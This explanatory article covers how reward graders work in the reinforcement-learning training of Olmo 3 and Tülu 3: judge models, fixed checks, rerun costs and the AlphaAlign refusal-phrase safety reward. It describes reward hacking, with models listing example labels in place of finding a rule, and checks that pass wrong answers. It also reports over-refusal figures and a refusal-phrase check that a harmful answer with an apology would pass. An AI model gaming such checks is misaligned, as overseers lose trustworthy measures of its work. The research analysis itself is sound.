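Qwen3 32B, the judge in reinforcement learning, had earlier written the preferred answers in Think's preference pairs. The team built those pairs without a judge. It took the rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better answer. If Qwen3 32B scores answers in its own style higher, reinforcement learning will reward a style the policy had already learned from the preference pairs.

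### Tülu 3 and its judge

Ai2 had separated the two kinds of grading more strictly a year earlier. *Tülu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training with fixed checks. The checks covered answers to two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and compliance with precise instructions. A judge graded only the preference data, before training. The judge, the August 6, 2024 version of GPT-4o, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.

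That version is available only until January 14, 2027, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Switching would change individual labels but might not affect average performance much, because preference labels from five different judges led to nearly equal performance in *Tülu 3*.

A newer judge did not automatically help Olmo 3. For part of Instruct's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and updated the models that wrote the answers. The resulting model was no better than one trained on the older data, and in some cases worse. They suspect the answers had all become too good, leaving little contrast within each pair. The data became useful when they took two of the four answers to each prompt from weaker models and used the worst of the four as the rejected answer. They also tried GPT-5 as the judge, but got better results with GPT-4.1.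 OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat that comparison.

### What an outsider can rerun

| | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the stored preference labels | Yes | Yes |
| Produce new labels with the original judge | Until January 14, 2027 | Same date for GPT-4.1; Think's pairs need no judge |
| Run the fixed checks | Yes | Yes |
| Run the judge used in reinforcement learning | There was none | Yes, with downloaded weights |

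Ai2 publishes the Tülu 3 training commands with the dataset names and most settings. The command for the first stage loads the "main" version of the starting model, which is whichever version is current, so a careful rerun should name a fixed version. According to Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*, it also released Tülu 3's scalar reward model and a later 8-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, which beat the original on almost all of its tests. Reusing the same graders therefore isn't enough to get the same policy. Results in *Tülu 3* also varied with the random seed.

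Olmo 3's reinforcement learning would be harder to repeat exactly, even with every file available. Some GPUs generate rollouts while others train the policy. The generating GPUs load new weights without pausing, so one version of the policy can begin an answer and the next can finish it. Where the switch falls in an answer depends on timing, which a random seed does not control. vLLM's deterministic mode could make the judge grade a given answer the same way each time, but a second run would produce different answers.

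Even a code check can give different results on different machines. Some of the test suites include cases meant to fail slow programs, so a program close to the time limit could pass on a fast server and fail on a slow one.

A rerun is also expensive. With the improved software, one pass through the data for a 7-billion-parameter Think model took seven days on five eight-GPU servers, or 6,720 GPU-hours. At the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $13,000. An outsider who wants to measure the variation between runs has to pay this several times. Before the improvements, a pass took 14 days on nine servers, or about 24,200 GPU-hours.

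### Checks that repeat their mistakes

A fixed check gives the same verdict every time, so it also repeats its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. If the correct answer is 12,345, the checker passes 12,346 on every run. A tolerance of one part in 10,000, which is sensible for measurements, would have this effect on whole numbers.

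Rule-based checks reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct answers on average. On general science questions, where an answer is often a phrase rather than a number, they accept only 35% to 58%. This is a good reason to have Olmo 3's judge compare answers to college-level questions with a reference answer, instead of matching the text by rule. In another audit, 38.5% of the 226,000 answers that a check had rejected were correct. Most of these differed from the reference answer only in language, format or notation.

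The settings of a check can matter as much as its design. The audit of mathematics checkers compared four configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. Two of them came from the same library and disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. The audit used rewritten reference answers, so disagreement on a policy's ordinary answers is probably lower. But someone who repeats a training run with the same library and a different setting may be using a substantially different reward. Gupta and Joshi also note that in *Tülu 3*, how the final answer was extracted could change a MATH score by up to 10 points.

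Test cases for code tend to make the opposite mistake and pass incorrect programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. Longer tests can also reject correct programs. On another benchmark, the original tests accepted 15% of the programs that longer tests rejected, and inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong.

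A check can also work as designed and still measure the wrong thing. In one benchmark for logical reasoning, a model has to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the check tests only whether the output gives the right labels. Models trained with such rewards learned to list each example's label without finding a rule, and one did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checks on the film review have the same weakness, because counting words and searching for commas don't measure whether the review is good.

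### Refusals as a fixed check

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no separate category of safety prompts. The safety data appears in the two earlier stages and makes up about 10% of Instruct's preference pairs. GPT-4.1 labelled some of these pairs, while others follow a fixed rule that the larger model's answer is marked as preferred.

For safety data, that rule can be consistently wrong. Qwen3 32B with thinking turned off, which wrote the preferred answers, refused only 25.7% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a test with disguised prompts. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model refused 83.5% of them before preference training and 51.5% afterwards. The rule may have contributed to this drop by rewarding Qwen3 32B's answers even when they complied with a harmful request. Preference training also improved how often the model answered harmless WildJailbreak prompts, from 86.9% to 99.6%.

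Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, tried a fixed check made for safety. Each training prompt has a label, harmful or harmless. The policy first reasons about whether the request is safe and then writes its answer, with tags marking the two parts. One program checks the tags. Another searches the answer for about 20 phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", and treats any match as a refusal. The safety reward is

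$$R = r_f V_f \pm r_a V_r$$

where $V_f$ is 1 if the format is correct, $V_r$ is 1 if the answer contains a refusal phrase, and $r_f$ and $r_a$ are fixed weights. The sign is plus for a harmful prompt and minus for a harmless one. With both weights at 1 and the correct format, the rewards are:

| Prompt | Refusal phrase found | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1, plus a bonus for helpfulness |

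The bonus comes from a scalar reward model, so the full method still needs a learned grader. Among answers to the same harmless prompt, only those that score above the average receive the bonus. The team also trained a version without the bonus, starting from a model with no instruction training. That version became much safer, but in a separate test, removing the bonus reduced the policy's general abilities.

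Someone also has to decide in advance which prompts are harmful. The difficult judgement is then about the prompt rather than the answer, so a developer can make it once, store it and correct it.

Training took fewer than 200 steps and used about 6,000 prompts plus a set of borderline ones. The next table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after training, and how often the models answered harmless prompts that resemble ones they should refuse. WildGuardTest contains fixed prompts, while PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting a harmful request until it works.

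| Model | WildGuardTest attacks | PAIR attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% |

These are large gains for such a simple reward. Zhang and colleagues say that the method reduces unnecessary refusals, but the largest model refused 6.9% of harmless prompts after training, up from 3.7%. With a rival method that alters the model's internal activations, the same model answered 98.9% of the harmless prompts, and 0.9% of WildGuardTest attacks succeeded. The effect on other skills was mixed. Llama's score on GSM8K fell by 8.3 points, while the two Qwen models gained 4.4 and 2.9.

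### What the phrase list misses

A refusal phrase is an imperfect proxy for a safe answer. An answer that begins "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then gives dangerous instructions counts as a refusal. An answer that declines in other words, such as "That could kill someone, so let's talk about what happened", counts as compliance. If an employee asks for a message to a manager, a draft containing "I cannot come in today" counts as refusing a harmless request. The program also ignores the reasoning, so it doesn't penalize the policy for harmful details there.

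Training probably does little to encourage the first of these errors, because a plain refusal earns the same reward and the prompt template supplies the sentence "Sorry, I can't comply". But the published tests might not reveal the error if it occurred. They apply the same refusal check before using Llama Guard, a safety classifier, so an answer with both an apology and harmful instructions could count as a failed attack.

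The second error may do more damage. In the example above, if a prompt about self-harm has the label "harmful", the stock refusal earns 2, while a supportive reply that offers help without using any of the listed phrases earns 1. Training would then push the policy away from the better reply.

A longer list of phrases would catch more refusals, but it would also match more harmless text. NVIDIA's *llm as judge*, documentation for a training toolkit, gives an example that uses a judge to identify refusals instead. When the prompt is safe, the policy receives a reward of 1 for complying, 0 for refusing, and 0.5 if the judge's verdict is unclear. The example sets the judge's temperature to zero and sends its requests to the same address as the policy's rollouts. If the policy runs at that address, it grades its own answers, and the judge changes with every update. A developer can avoid this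 by running the judge on a separate server with fixed weights.

### The data that still needs a judge

Some safety decisions depend on what the answer says, even when nobody disputes the prompt. If a chemistry student asks about a toxic gas, it may be appropriate to explain why two cleaning products react to produce it, but not how to make it in quantity. Both answers comply with the request, neither contains a refusal phrase, and they can differ in only a few details. A filter based on a list of forbidden chemicals would reject both.

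Many instructions have the same problem. The teacher in *HIPO* must always reply with a question and never give answers. A program can test whether the reply ends in a question mark, but a policy could pass that test by listing all eight parts of speech and adding "Does that help?" The grader has to understand both the student's question and the reply to notice that the reply gives the answer away. Tone, tact and the usefulness of open-ended advice have no answer key, and Olmo 3 uses Qwen3 32B to judge them.

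A single prompt can also need both kinds of grader. If a user asks for a kind rejection letter of at most 150 words, a program can count the words more reliably than a judge, but only a judge can assess the kindness. Olmo 3 assigns graders by type of prompt, so answers to a precise-instruction prompt are graded only by functions. A developer could instead require the answer to pass the word count before the judge scores it. This would save judge calls on answers that are too long, and a curt 40-word letter would no longer earn full marks.
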